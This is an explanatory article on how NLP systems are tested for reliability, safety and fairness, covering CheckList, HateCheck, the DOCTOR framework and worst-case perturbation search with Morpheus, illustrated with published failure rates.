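# Reliability testing frameworks for natural language processing systems, and what they show about safety and fairness

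## What reliability means and how it differs from safety and fairness

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that deals with human language. NLP systems translate posts, grade essays, filter abuse and answer customers' questions. Reliability testing checks whether a system keeps working for the people and under the conditions it will encounter in use. Aerospace and other engineering industries have established tests and standards for this, but developers of NLP systems have mostly relied on a narrower measure, accuracy on a fixed set of test questions.

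Rufus, the shopping assistant in Amazon's US app and website, illustrates the difference between reliability and fairness. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) tested Rufus with several versions of questions that Amazon had published as examples. When two letters were swapped in a question about OLED televisions, Rufus replied that "Olde TVs" are known for their vintage aesthetic. On the product page for a jacket, Rufus found the care instructions when asked "is this jacket machine washable?" When the verb was left out ("this jacket machine washable?"), it usually searched for other products instead of answering. Across all the product questions of this kind, Rufus failed on 6 of 108 (6 percent) with the verb and 25 of 36 (69 percent) without it.

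This problem would barely show in held-out accuracy, which a developer measures by setting aside part of the data before training and counting how many of those examples the finished system gets right. The examples come from the same source as the training data, so they contain the same kinds of writing in much the same proportions. Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Plex*, observe that the conditions of deployment are often very different. Even when the test set includes a rare kind of writing, it has little effect on the average. Suppose that 2 in every 100 held-out questions leave out the verb, and that the chatbot fails at the rates above. Its overall error rate would be about 7 percent, compared with 6 percent if there were no such questions. Yet Tan, Joty and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems*, found that the field still commonly treated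 "testing" and "measuring held-out accuracy" as the same thing.

### Four meanings of one word

Tan and colleagues took their definition of reliability from a 2017 software engineering vocabulary published by the IEEE and two international standards organisations. It defines reliability as how well something carries out "specified functions under specified conditions for a specified period of time", and robustness as how well a system goes on working "in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions".

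Tan and colleagues preferred the word "reliability" because they wanted to challenge the habit in NLP of calling any input unlike the training data "noisy". A person in Singapore who types in Singaporean English is producing valid input. Under the reliability definition, the tester first has to write down the conditions, which for a language system include which communities will use it and how they write.

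The claim that a model is "robust to typos" is too loose to test unless it names the kind of typo. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) compares the accuracy of Japanese language models under several kinds of typing error. Wrong characters lowered accuracy substantially. Swapping words for others that sound the same lowered it by 0.004 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Errors from the software that converts keystrokes into Japanese script did not lower accuracy, even when they had turned "ImageNet" into a barely legible string.

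Software engineers often define reliability as a probability. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the American National Standards Institute's definition, which is the chance that software runs without failure for a stated time in a stated environment. For language models, the paper counts tasks instead of hours and weights them by how often users bring them (the operational profile). If each task fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of completing n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that gets 95 percent of tasks right therefore has about a 36 percent chance of completing twenty in a row without a failure (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Independence is a reasonable assumption when every task starts in a fresh session, but not in a long conversation,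 where an early mistake affects what comes after.

Psychologists and examiners, by contrast, call a measurement reliable if it is repeatable, so that the same candidate gets about the same mark on another day or from another examiner. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is reliable in this sense. Rufus was too, because it consistently gave the same reply, even a wrong one, when Harvey and colleagues repeated a prompt. The psychometric meaning is most useful when applied to the marking of a test. If raters disagree about what counts as an acceptable answer, or the marking scheme changes, the measured failure rate can change even though the system has not. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns against mistaking such a change for a change in the system.

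Tran and colleagues at Google and the University of Oxford define reliability most broadly. They call a model reliable if it works consistently across real-world settings, which they break down into uncertainty, robust generalisation and adaptation. The model should represent its own uncertainty, so that it can pass a question to a human expert when its confidence is low. It should generalise, so that a classifier trained on photographs of dogs can also recognise drawings of them, and it should adapt to new data from a handful of examples. The team tested these abilities with ten types of task on 40 datasets of images and text. Uncertainty is a useful addition to the definition, because a wrong answer usually does less damage if it comes with a warning. But the definition doesn't refer to particular users, so a model could do well on all ten types of task and a tester would still not know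 how it handles a shopper who leaves out "is".

### Reliable, safe, fair

Safety is freedom from intolerable harm, and a system can be reliable without being safe. Tan and colleagues describe a 2017 case in which Facebook's software translated an innocuous post, "good morning", as "attack them", and police arrested the man who wrote it. That error would be intolerable even if the software translated 99,999 of every 100,000 posts correctly, but a failure rate doesn't show how severe each failure is. A system can also be reliable but unsafe because engineers count failures against a specification. If the specification doesn't require a chatbot to refuse any questions, one that answers everything, including questions it ought to decline, has no failures on record.

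The jacket answers show the opposite. Rufus failed often, and when it did, the shopper got links to other jackets and had to read the product page. Zhao points out that frequent harmless errors lower reliability without creating a safety hazard. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of fail-safe design, where a system may break down all the time but never catastrophically. Safety and reliability statistics are the same only when every failure is catastrophic.

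Fairness, in the tests that matter here, means that a system works equally well for different groups and does not change its output because of an irrelevant sign of group membership. A chatbot that got the jacket question wrong 69 percent of the time in every phrasing would be useless, but it would treat everyone equally. Rufus had that error rate only on a phrasing common in African American English and Singaporean English, and was wrong 6 percent of the time on the others. This is a quality-of-service harm, which means that a system works less well for some people than for others. The error rate across all 144 questions, about 22 percent, hides this difference. An error too small to count as a safety problem can still be unfair if the same people keep getting it.

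Those figures warrant some caution because software generated the dialect versions of the questions and the sample of 36 is small. Harvey and colleagues have evidence about a form of sentence, but not about how often real speakers use it when writing to Rufus.

A system can have equal error rates across groups and still treat individuals unfairly. If a tester changes "he" to "she" throughout a set of job applications, overall accuracy might stay the same even though many individual decisions flip, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. Equal error rates and consistent individual decisions therefore need separate tests.

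### The parts of a test

The jacket question illustrates how a reliability test works. The tester starts with an input, here the question and the product page, and makes a controlled change to it, called a perturbation. Dropping "is" changes the grammar but not the spelling, so any change in the answer has one likely cause. For this reason, Tan and colleagues favour tests that vary only one dimension. They also want that dimension to be narrow enough to act on, such as "gender pronouns" rather than "gender".

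The tester must also state how the outputs for the original and changed inputs should relate. Dropping "is" should not change the answer, which makes this an invariance test, but replacing "machine washable" with "waterproof" should. If the tester gets this relation wrong, the test results are invalid. Early research on adversarial attacks, in which researchers search for input changes that make a model fail, often altered the meaning of the text and then counted the model's new answer as an error.

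A person or program then has to decide whether each output is a failure. Testers call this the oracle. Harvey and colleagues marked Rufus's answers by hand, and counted an answer about a product as correct if it pointed to relevant text on the product page. In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) used a program to check whether the output contained the expected answer. This takes little work and is repeatable, but it marks a correct answer wrong if it is worded differently. The right oracle depends on the system's job. Refusing to answer a direct question is probably a failure for a customer-service chatbot, but it is the intended behavior for a tutoring chatbot instructed not to give away the solution.

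With the outputs marked, the tester has to combine many scores into one. Let n be the number of inputs, Cᵢ the set of variants of input i, and s(c) the score on variant c, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Tan and colleagues set out two ways of doing it:

- Average-case score = (1/n) × the sum over all inputs of the mean of s(c) across Cᵢ
- Worst-case score = (1/n) × the sum over all inputs of the minimum of s(c) across Cᵢ

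Suppose a system is tested on 100 questions, each worded five ways. If it fails on exactly one wording of every question, its average-case score is 80 percent and its worst-case score is zero. If it fails on all five wordings of only 20 questions, both scores are 80 percent. From the average alone, we can't distinguish a system that always fails on certain questions from one that can fail on any question, depending on the wording.

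An average-case score describes real use only if the tested variants occur in realistic proportions, while a worst-case score requires only that each variant could occur. But a worst-case score can only fall or stay the same as the tester tries more variants, so two worst-case scores are comparable only if the searches were equally thorough.

To decide whether a system passes, testers compare its score with a threshold fixed in advance. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a billing chatbot passes only if the upper 95 percent confidence bound on its rate of serious failures is below 2.5 percent of conversations. The test finds a rate of 1.8 percent, but because it covers a limited number of conversations, the upper bound is 2.9 percent and the chatbot does not pass. Its true failure rate may still be acceptable, but the test provides too little evidence to accept it.

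### The model, the system and the view from outside

A language model is a program that generates text by predicting the next word or piece of a word. People generally use systems that combine a model with written instructions, content filters, search tools and databases. Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus, for example, combines one of the company's own models with a component that looks things up in the product catalogue and customer reviews. Tan and colleagues excluded raw language models from reliability testing because it is unclear how to judge their performance. General-purpose chatbots have since made the distinction between models and systems less clear, but testers still have to specify a task before they can count failures at it.

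Test results for a model may not apply to a system built on it. Khan Academy's tutoring chatbot, Khanmigo, sends numerical problems to a calculator, so a test of the model alone could find arithmetic errors that pupils never see.

Failures can also start outside the language model. Perçin and colleagues tested systems in which a retriever fetches documents and a language model uses them to answer questions. They gave these systems questions with typos, such as "when does the cannes film festival takr place". Without documents, typos made the models perform much worse. With the correct documents, the models mostly recovered, at least when there were few typos.

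For one pairing of retriever and language model, tested on general-knowledge questions with typos, the drop in the whole system's score correlated more strongly with the drop in the retriever's score (0.35 to 0.40) than with the drop in the model's own score when it was given correct documents (0.03 to 0.06). A team that tested only the language model would have missed much of the effect of typos. None of these correlations is strong, however, and the models were small ones from 2023 and 2024. On biomedical questions with ambiguous wording, the drop in the model's own score was the better predictor.

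People outside the company that runs a system usually have only black-box access, so they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot inspect the parameters, the instructions or the retriever. Tan and colleagues recommend writing tests for that situation even when more access is available. The same test then works on many systems, and a regulator can write it without the developer's help and keep it hidden so that the developer cannot tune the system to pass. However, black-box tests cannot identify which component caused a failure. Harvey and colleagues showed that a missing verb was enough to make Rufus fail, but with query access alone they could not tell whether the fault lay in the language model or in the component that searches the catalogue.

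## The CheckList method of behavioural testing

Software engineers often test a program without looking at its code. They list what it should be able to do, feed it inputs for each item on the list, and check the outputs. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought this practice, called behavioural testing, to language systems. Their method, CheckList, has a list of abilities to test, three types of test, and free software for producing test sentences in bulk. Their main example was sentiment analysis, in which a program labels text as positive, negative or neutral. Companies use it to sort customer comments about them.

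### Capabilities and test types

A tester using CheckList fills in a table whose rows are capabilities and whose columns are the three types of test. Some cells stay empty because not every type of test suits every capability. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest starting with ten capabilities: vocabulary, taxonomy (synonyms and antonyms), robustness to typos and irrelevant additions, named people and places, fairness, the order of events, negation, coreference (working out whom "she" refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic. Testers add rows for any other capabilities their task requires.

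A minimum functionality test is a set of short, easy sentences with known answers, similar to the unit tests programmers write for small pieces of code. To test negation, Ribeiro and colleagues wrote sentences such as "I didn't love the food", which any reader would call negative. Google's commercial sentiment service got 76.4 percent of them wrong.

In one of the invariance tests, a tweet asked the airline JetBlue to be the first to fly to Cuba. Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" should not affect the sentiment, but swaps of this kind changed Google's label 20.8 percent of the time. To avoid counting borderline cases, Ribeiro and colleagues recorded a failure only if the label changed and the model's probability moved by more than 0.1.

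In a directional expectation test, the change should move the output in a particular direction, or at least not in the opposite one. If the tester adds "You are lame" to a tweet complaining about an airline's service, the sentiment score should not become more positive. Google's score rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6 percent of such cases. Neither this test nor the invariance test needs labelled tweets, because the tester only compares two outputs.

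Writing hundreds of sentences by hand is slow, so CheckList uses templates. The negation sentences came from the pattern "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}", where each slot has a list of fillers, such as "didn't" or "can't say I" for the negation, "love" or "like" for the verb, and "food", "flight" or "service" for the thing. The software produces every combination, so five negations, eight verbs and ten things would give 400 sentences. The variety helps because a model may handle "didn't" but fail on "can't say I". Testers who run out of fillers can use a language model to fill the blank in "I really ___ the flight". It suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", and the tester sorts these into positive and negative lists.

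### Failure rates in 2019 and 2020

Ribeiro and colleagues ran their tests in November 2019 on paid services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and got similar results in April 2020. They also tested two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, that had been trained to classify sentiment using film reviews. The figures below are the percentages of test cases each system failed.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
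|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Place name changed | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Negative phrase added | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Opinion that changed ("I used to hate this airline, although now I like it") | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| Negated criticism ("The food is not poor") | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
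| Negation at the end ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't") | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Neutral sentence ("The company is Australian") | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |

The research models did badly on neutral sentences because their training data contained only positive and negative labels. They beat the commercial services on almost all the other tests, even though the services were advertised for social media and the research models were trained only on film reviews.

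BERT's results also show that a model can score well on held-out data and still handle negation poorly. It labelled 92.7 percent of held-out film reviews correctly, and 91.5 percent of those that contained a negation. But it failed 84.8 percent of the test cases with the negation at the end, probably because the test sentences lack the other clues to the verdict that real reviews contain.

Because the tester chose the patterns and words, these percentages do not show how many customers' messages a service would get wrong.

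To test fairness, Ribeiro and colleagues used sentences such as "I am a black woman", changing the group named. All three commercial services correctly classified these sentences as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues conclude only that the services were not unfair enough to fail such a simple test. BERT classified the sentence as negative every time the adjective was "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and as positive when it was "Asian" or "straight".

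A larger version of BERT, trained to answer questions about a passage, was given statements like "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. It wrongly picked the man in 89.1 percent of these cases. When the woman was the one who was not a doctor, it wrongly picked her in only 3.2 percent. The pattern reversed with "secretary", where it wrongly picked the man in 4.0 percent of cases and the woman in 60.5 percent.

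If the tester had pooled equal numbers of the two doctor arrangements, the error rate would have been about 46 percent and would have looked like only a weakness with negation. The model did have that weakness, failing 67.5 percent of the paper's general tests on passages containing a negation. It may often have ignored the "not" and fallen back on a stereotype. If so, fixing the negation fault might remove most of the visible bias but leave the stereotyped association in place, and it could still affect answers about other ambiguous sentences.

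### Trials with developers

Ribeiro and colleagues also checked whether other people could find faults this way. They held a session of about five hours with the Microsoft team behind the company's sentiment service, which already had its own benchmarks for features such as negation and emojis. The team thought of roughly 30 tests, about half of them minimum functionality tests, and there was time to build about 20. Some covered things the researchers had not considered, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou" and implied complaints like "I wish it was good". The team found many bugs it had not known about and planned to fix them. The paper gives no count of these bugs, and without a comparison group, the session could not show how many of them five hours of ordinary testing would have found.

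A second study did have a comparison group. Eighteen practitioners, eight from industry and ten from academia, each spent two hours testing a version of BERT that judged whether two questions on the website Quora meant the same thing. Six worked unaided, six received the list of capabilities, and six received both the list and the template software. All wrote only minimum functionality tests and rated the severity of each failure on a five-point scale.

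Unaided testers found an average of 2.2 bugs each that were rated 3 ("worth investigating and fixing") or higher. Those with the list found 5.5, and those with the list and the templates found 6.2. The templates raised the number of cases per test from 5 to 198, but the list accounted for most of the increase in bugs found. Unaided testers examined about three capabilities each, compared with more than seven in the other groups. At least in a short session, much of CheckList's value seems to come from reminding people what to test. The groups were small, and participants rated the severity of the bugs they found themselves, although a new rater who had written no tests gave nearly identical totals.

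### HateCheck

Hate-speech detectors can do harm by missing abuse, which leaves its targets unprotected, or by flagging harmless posts, which may silence the people they are supposed to protect. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) adapted CheckList to this task in *HateCheck*. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate, then chose 29 functions to test, such as recognising threats or slurs. Eighteen of the tests contain hateful statements, and the other eleven contain harmless statements that resemble them, such as "I love immigrants" in contrast to "I hate immigrants". Five trained annotators checked each case, and 3,728 were kept.

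Röttger and colleagues ran the suite on two versions of BERT, each trained on a different set of labelled tweets, and on two commercial detectors, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The first four rows below give the percentage of harmless cases each detector wrongly flagged, and the last row gives the percentage of hateful cases it missed.

| Cases | BERT, smaller tweet set | BERT, larger tweet set | Perspective | SiftNinja |
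|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral statement naming a group | 79.4 | 41.3 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| Positive statement naming a group | 78.3 | 47.1 | 46.0 | 0.0 |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 87.2 | 88.0 | 96.2 | 3.8 |
| Reply that quotes hate to condemn it | 73.4 | 67.1 | 84.4 | 20.2 |
| All hateful cases (missed) | 24.5 | 34.5 | 10.5 | 91.0 |

Perspective caught the most hate but also flagged nearly half of the positive statements about protected groups. SiftNinja flagged none of these and missed 91 percent of the hate. A tester who looked only at harmless mentions would have ranked SiftNinja first. The figures for the commercial systems also depend on cutoffs the researchers chose, such as a score of 50 percent for Perspective. A higher cutoff would flag fewer harmless posts and miss more abuse.

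Most cases come from templates in which only the named group changes, so the suite also works as a fairness test. The BERT model trained on the smaller set misclassified 65 percent of the cases about women, compared with 26 to 31 percent for each of the other six groups. Perspective misclassified about 20 percent of the cases for every group.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the suite to ten more languages. It left out reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility, because most of the languages had no direct equivalents. People who know the language have to write such tests anew, which limits how far a ready-made suite can be reused in other languages.

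### The case against hand-written tests

The Association for Computational Linguistics gave CheckList its best paper award in 2020. A year later, Tan and colleagues called it an invaluable first step but argued that it may still make systems look more reliable than they are. People write most of the test cases, and nobody can guess which inputs will make a model with hundreds of millions of parameters fail, so the cases they think of are unlikely to be the worst ones. CheckList's typo test, for example, swaps one pair of letters in each tweet, and a different swap might affect the model more. Tan and colleagues wanted a program to search for the worst swap.

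Hand-written cases have some advantages over automated search. A developer who learns that the model fails on "The food is not poor" knows that it mishandles negation. Many automated attacks change several things at once and produce unnatural text, as Tan and colleagues observed, which makes the failures harder to interpret. A fixed suite also needs no new search for each model, and scores are comparable because every model is tested on the same cases. Ribeiro and colleagues aimed to test cases that should be easy, and did not claim to cover worst-case security problems.

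This defence is convincing when a model fails. Two commercial services got every sentence with a final negation wrong, and discovering this did not require a search. The defence is much weaker when a model passes, because the result rules out one weakness and little more. Röttger and colleagues make the same point about HateCheck and recommend using it alongside real held-out data. As models pass more of the easy cases, users learn less from the suites.

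### Automated successors

Researchers have tried to make tests harder and more varied by having language models help write them. *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024), a survey, describes AdaTest, a 2022 tool that Ribeiro developed with Scott Lundberg. A language model proposes tests and a person guides it, which reportedly made users five to ten times more effective at finding bugs.

In *AutoTestForge*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2025) automated most of the process. They cite an estimate that an annotator needs an hour to write five to seven templates covering one or two capabilities. In their system, a large language model writes the templates, CheckList's software fills them in, and another model varies the wording. Five smaller models then vote on whether each sentence fits its intended label. The program discards a case as too easy if all five agree with the label and keeps it if three or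 four do. If fewer agree, a language model rewrites the case. The program then swaps in related words, adds details such as nationality or religion, and introduces typos and adversarial changes.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, failed 2.16 percent of the sentiment cases generated from human-written templates, and 37.38 percent after AutoTestForge expanded them. AutoTestForge had discarded the cases that all five voting models got right, which left the harder ones, so the higher figure doesn't mean that GPT-4o misjudges a third of ordinary sentences.

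Some labels may also be wrong. Xing and colleagues give the example of "delicious food" becoming "acceptable food" when the program swaps related words, and they added a filter to limit such changes. But the final selection keeps every case where at least one voting model's prediction differs from the label, so it is likely to include sentences whose meaning has changed. Human ideas still seemed to help, as the expanded human templates produced an average sentiment failure rate of 35.33 percent across four large models, compared with 20.46 percent for templates written entirely by AI.

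*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) also reports false alarms, in a much larger experiment. In software engineering, metamorphic testing means checking how outputs relate when inputs change, and CheckList's invariance and directional tests are examples of it. The researchers collected 191 such relations from earlier papers, automated 36 and ran about 561,000 tests on three language models. On average, 18 percent of the tests reported a failure. The researchers examined 937 of these reports by hand and found many false alarms, mostly because automatic edits to language do not reliably preserve meaning.

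Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, applied CheckList's categories to in-context learning, in which a user teaches a model a task by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. They altered 50 chat messages and 50 yes-or-no questions (by hand, except for the typos) and checked whether the answers from GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash changed or stayed the same as expected. With no worked examples, GPT-4o passed 84 to 88 percent of the sentiment tests, depending on the capability, and Gemini passed 74 to 90 percent. Negation in questions without background information was harder, and GPT-4o passed 66 percent of those tests and Gemini 60 percent. Adding worked examples did not reliably help. On the same negation tests, GPT-4o passed 68 percent with one example and 60 percent with several.

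With 50 items, a measured pass rate of 84 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 72 to 92 percent, so most differences between capabilities could be due to chance. The fairness examples have a separate problem. GPT-4o answered that it would be possible to seat every US Chief Justice on a Boeing 737, then reversed its answer when the question specified every "female Chief Justice". No woman had held that office, so the added word changed what the question asked. Both models are also well behind current ones.

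### Newer models on HateCheck

Researchers have kept using the same HateCheck cases, so we can compare models over a longer period. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports error rates for three language models, averaged over different definitions of hate speech. Meta's Llama-3 wrongly flagged 8 percent of neutral statements naming a group and 15 percent of positive ones, far fewer than the BERT models of 2020 did. But it also flagged 94 percent of replies that quoted hate to condemn it.

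*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, September 2026) ran the suite on four current commercial models (DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash). The models' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases, was between 95 and 97 percent. Perspective's would have been about 69 percent in 2020. Some of the improvement may be because the test cases have been public for years and were in the newer models' training data.

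Some of the remaining errors come from different definitions of hate. All four models failed on the same case 9.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and these shared errors were mostly on abuse of individuals. HateCheck labels "You make me sick" as not hateful because it does not attack a protected group, but the models' outputs fit a broader definition.

The gap for women remains when the wording is the same for every group. Wang and Song took the 325 hateful templates that exist for all seven groups and, for each template, subtracted the average error on the other six groups from the error on the group in question. The average of these differences is the group's excess error. Hy4 missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek 4.4 points more often. For example, Hy4 did not flag "I really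 can't stand women like you", but did flag the sentence when it named any other group.

Wang and Song had also prompted the models to explain their answers. In 30 templates, Hy4 missed the version about women but caught versions about other groups. In 22 of these, its explanation described the statement about women as personal dislike or as not targeting a group, while its explanation for at least one other group cited protected status. These explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answers, but they suggest that telling it women are a protected group could help. Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. The gap for women remained, and one model began to miss more hate against immigrants, a group that the definition does not name.

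## The six-step DOCTOR framework

CheckList requires people to think of the cases that might break a system. Tan and colleagues wanted people to decide which kinds of variation matter and a program to search for the failures. They named their 2021 framework DOCTOR after the initials of its six steps.

| Step | Who acts | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define reliability requirements | Experts and advocates for the people affected | Knowledge of the users, their language and the harm a failure would do | Dimensions, metrics and thresholds |
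| Operationalize dimensions as distributions | NLP practitioners, advised by the experts | The chosen dimensions | A source of variants for each dimension |
| Construct tests | Development team, company or regulator | Variants, example inputs and the desired outputs | Average-case and worst-case tests |
| Test the system and report results | The same three, each with its own tests | The tests and the system | Scores, a pass or a fail, and the inputs that caused failures |
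| Observe the deployed system | The operator, with users and their advocates | Complaints and experience after launch | Problems that the tests missed |
| Refine requirements and tests | Experts and advocates, then the testers | Those problems | New or revised dimensions, thresholds and tests |

The paper defines a stakeholder as anyone the system's predictions affect, and an actor as someone with influence over its design, testing or deployment. A pupil whose essay a program marks is a stakeholder, but will probably have influence only through a representative, such as a student union.

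### Choosing the dimensions

The experts and advocates first ask on which dimensions to test the system, which metrics to use, and what score is acceptable on each dimension.

Tan and colleagues divide the work on dimensions by profession. Linguists propose general features of language, such as alternative spellings. Domain experts know the quirks of the task, for example that an essay marker should not reward length. Ethicists and social scientists propose sensitive attributes, such as gender or disability. Few teams can assemble all these experts for every product, so Tan and colleagues expect ethicists to work at the level of the company or the industry, and NLP practitioners with some ethics training to stand in for them on development teams. Teams cannot test every dimension, so the advocates help decide which to test first.

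The panel also asks which language varieties people will use with the system, how these differ from the training data, and what would happen to the least represented users if the system worked worse for them. The answers may persuade the panel that nobody should build the system.

The panel checks whether a dimension is usable by putting it into the question "What is the system's performance when exposed to variation along dimension d?" "Gender" is too vague, because a programmer would not know whether to change names, pronouns, job titles or writing style. With "gender pronouns", a program can turn "She forgot her keys" into "He forgot his keys" and "They forgot their keys". A dimension is a distribution in the sense that the tester must be able to draw variants from it and, for an average-case test, must know how common each variant is.

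Tan and colleagues list possible dimensions in a taxonomy, which the table below condenses.

| Family | Area | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic phenomena | Spelling and punctuation | Accidental misspellings, "thru", emojis |
| | Word forms | Endings that mark tense or number |
| | Vocabulary and idiom | "Fries" or "chips", loanwords |
| | Sentence structure | Word order, "stand on line" or "stand in line" |
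| | Conversation | Formality, switching between languages |
| Sensitive attributes | Gender, race, age, religion, sexual orientation, disability, place of origin | Pronouns, names, reclaimed slurs, city names |
| Malicious attacks | With or without access to the model's internals | Word substitutions chosen to make the model fail |

A single score for all unusual writing would hide large differences between these rows. *NL-Augmenter* (2021), a collection of programs that alter text, gives results for four models. For the most fragile, a version of RoBERTa, changes to characters lowered performance by over 31 percent on average, changes to word forms by 28 percent, and changes to vocabulary by only 4.4 percent.

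Two teams testing the same narrow dimension, such as "typos", may still write programs that produce different typos. *perturber* (2026) offers a catalogue of 68 perturbations in 11 families, each with a fixed definition, so that scores from different studies become comparable. A standard catalogue is less help with the local concerns that Tan and colleagues want the requirements to reflect, because it may omit, for example, the spellings that matter in Singapore.

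### Turning an attack into a test

Tan and colleagues take the search from adversarial attacks and restrict it to variants along one dimension, which makes the failures easier to interpret. Their Algorithm 1 works as follows:

1. Take an example input and the output the system should give for it.
2. Draw a set of variants of the input along the chosen dimension.
3. Run the system on every variant and score each output against the desired one.
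4. For an average-case test, record the mean of these scores. For a worst-case test, record the lowest score and the variant that produced it.
5. After the last example, add up the recorded scores and divide by the number of examples.

In an invariance test, the desired output is the correct output for the original input. Without the restriction in the second instruction, the worst-case test is an ordinary adversarial attack.

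Suppose a company uses a program to sort customers' messages by topic. A tester takes five messages and misspells each in four ways. In the table, 1 means the program sorted the variant correctly and 0 means it did not.

| Message | Letters swapped | Vowels dropped | Letter doubled | Texting spelling | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
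| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

The program handled 15 of the 20 variants, so its average-case score is 75 percent. It handled every spelling of only two of the five messages, so its worst-case score is 40 percent, 35 points lower. Messages 3 and 5 lower the worst-case score equally, although the program failed on one spelling of message 3 and three spellings of message 5.

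Tan and colleagues recommend stating the threshold as the relative difference between the average-case and worst-case scores, which here is 35/75, or about 47 percent. But this threshold ignores how good the system is overall. A program with an average-case score of 10 percent and a worst-case score of 9 percent would have a relative difference of 10 percent and might pass. A standard would also need a minimum score.

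The relative difference also depends on how many variants the tester tries. If a program has an independent 5 percent chance of failing on each variant, and the tester tries four variants per message, its expected worst-case score is 81 percent (0.95⁴) and the relative difference is 14 percent. With twenty variants, the worst-case score falls to 36 percent and the relative difference rises to 62 percent. A threshold therefore means little unless the requirements also specify how the tester searches for variants.

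### Whether the worst-case score is a lower bound

According to Tan and colleagues, performance on the worst-case examples is a "valid lower bound" for the dimension. In the example above, this is true of the four spellings tested. If the five messages are equally common, the program will sort at least 40 percent of messages correctly, whichever of those spellings customers prefer.

The reported worst-case score of 40 percent may be too high if customers use a spelling that the tester left out. For example, if the program fails on message 1 when the customer runs two words together, the real worst-case score is at most 1/5, or 20 percent. An incomplete search can only miss failures, so it either overstates worst-case performance or gets it right.

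A tester has to cover every variant to get a true lower bound. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020) defines "exhaustive accuracy" as the share of inputs for which the model correctly classifies every string in a specified set of variants. Such sets quickly become too large to check string by string. A sentence with ten words that can each take four forms has 4¹⁰ versions, more than a million.

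The score can also be too low if some variants change the meaning of a message. Even an exhaustive search covers only the messages in the test, so the system may do worse on others.

### Morpheus

A year before DOCTOR, several of the same researchers built a worst-case test for one dimension, inflection (changes in word form that mark things like tense and number). In *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations*, Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020) introduced Morpheus, a program that varies inflections. They chose this dimension because second-language speakers and speakers of dialects such as African American English often inflect words differently from the standard variety.

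Morpheus goes through a sentence one word at a time. For each noun, verb or adjective, it tries every form that belongs to the same part of speech and keeps the one that worsens the model's answer the most. It stops once the model fails completely. If that hasn't happened by the end of the sentence, it tries again from the last word to the first. In one case it turned "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" into "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?", and the model's answer changed from "2018" to no answer.

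This method, called greedy search, is fast. One pass over the sentence with a million versions takes about forty trials. But because Morpheus fixes its choice for each word before moving to the next, it can miss a combination that would have produced a worse result.

The table gives results for SpanBERT, a question-answering model that finds answers in Wikipedia passages. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on questions that the passage answers.

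| Questions | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 88.52 |
| Random inflections | 84.88 |
| Morpheus, choosing each word's form separately | 74.38 |
| Morpheus, choosing word by word in sequence | 69.47 |

Random inflection is roughly an average-case test, and SpanBERT looks robust on it, losing under four points. The full search lowered its score by another 15 points, which in DOCTOR's terms is a relative difference of about 18 percent.

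The two Morpheus rows show that an incomplete search can overstate a model's worst-case score. Choosing each word's form independently is faster because a computer can try all the words in parallel, but it finds fewer damaging combinations. For SpanBERT, this overstates the score by about five points. A better search than the sequential one might lower the score further.

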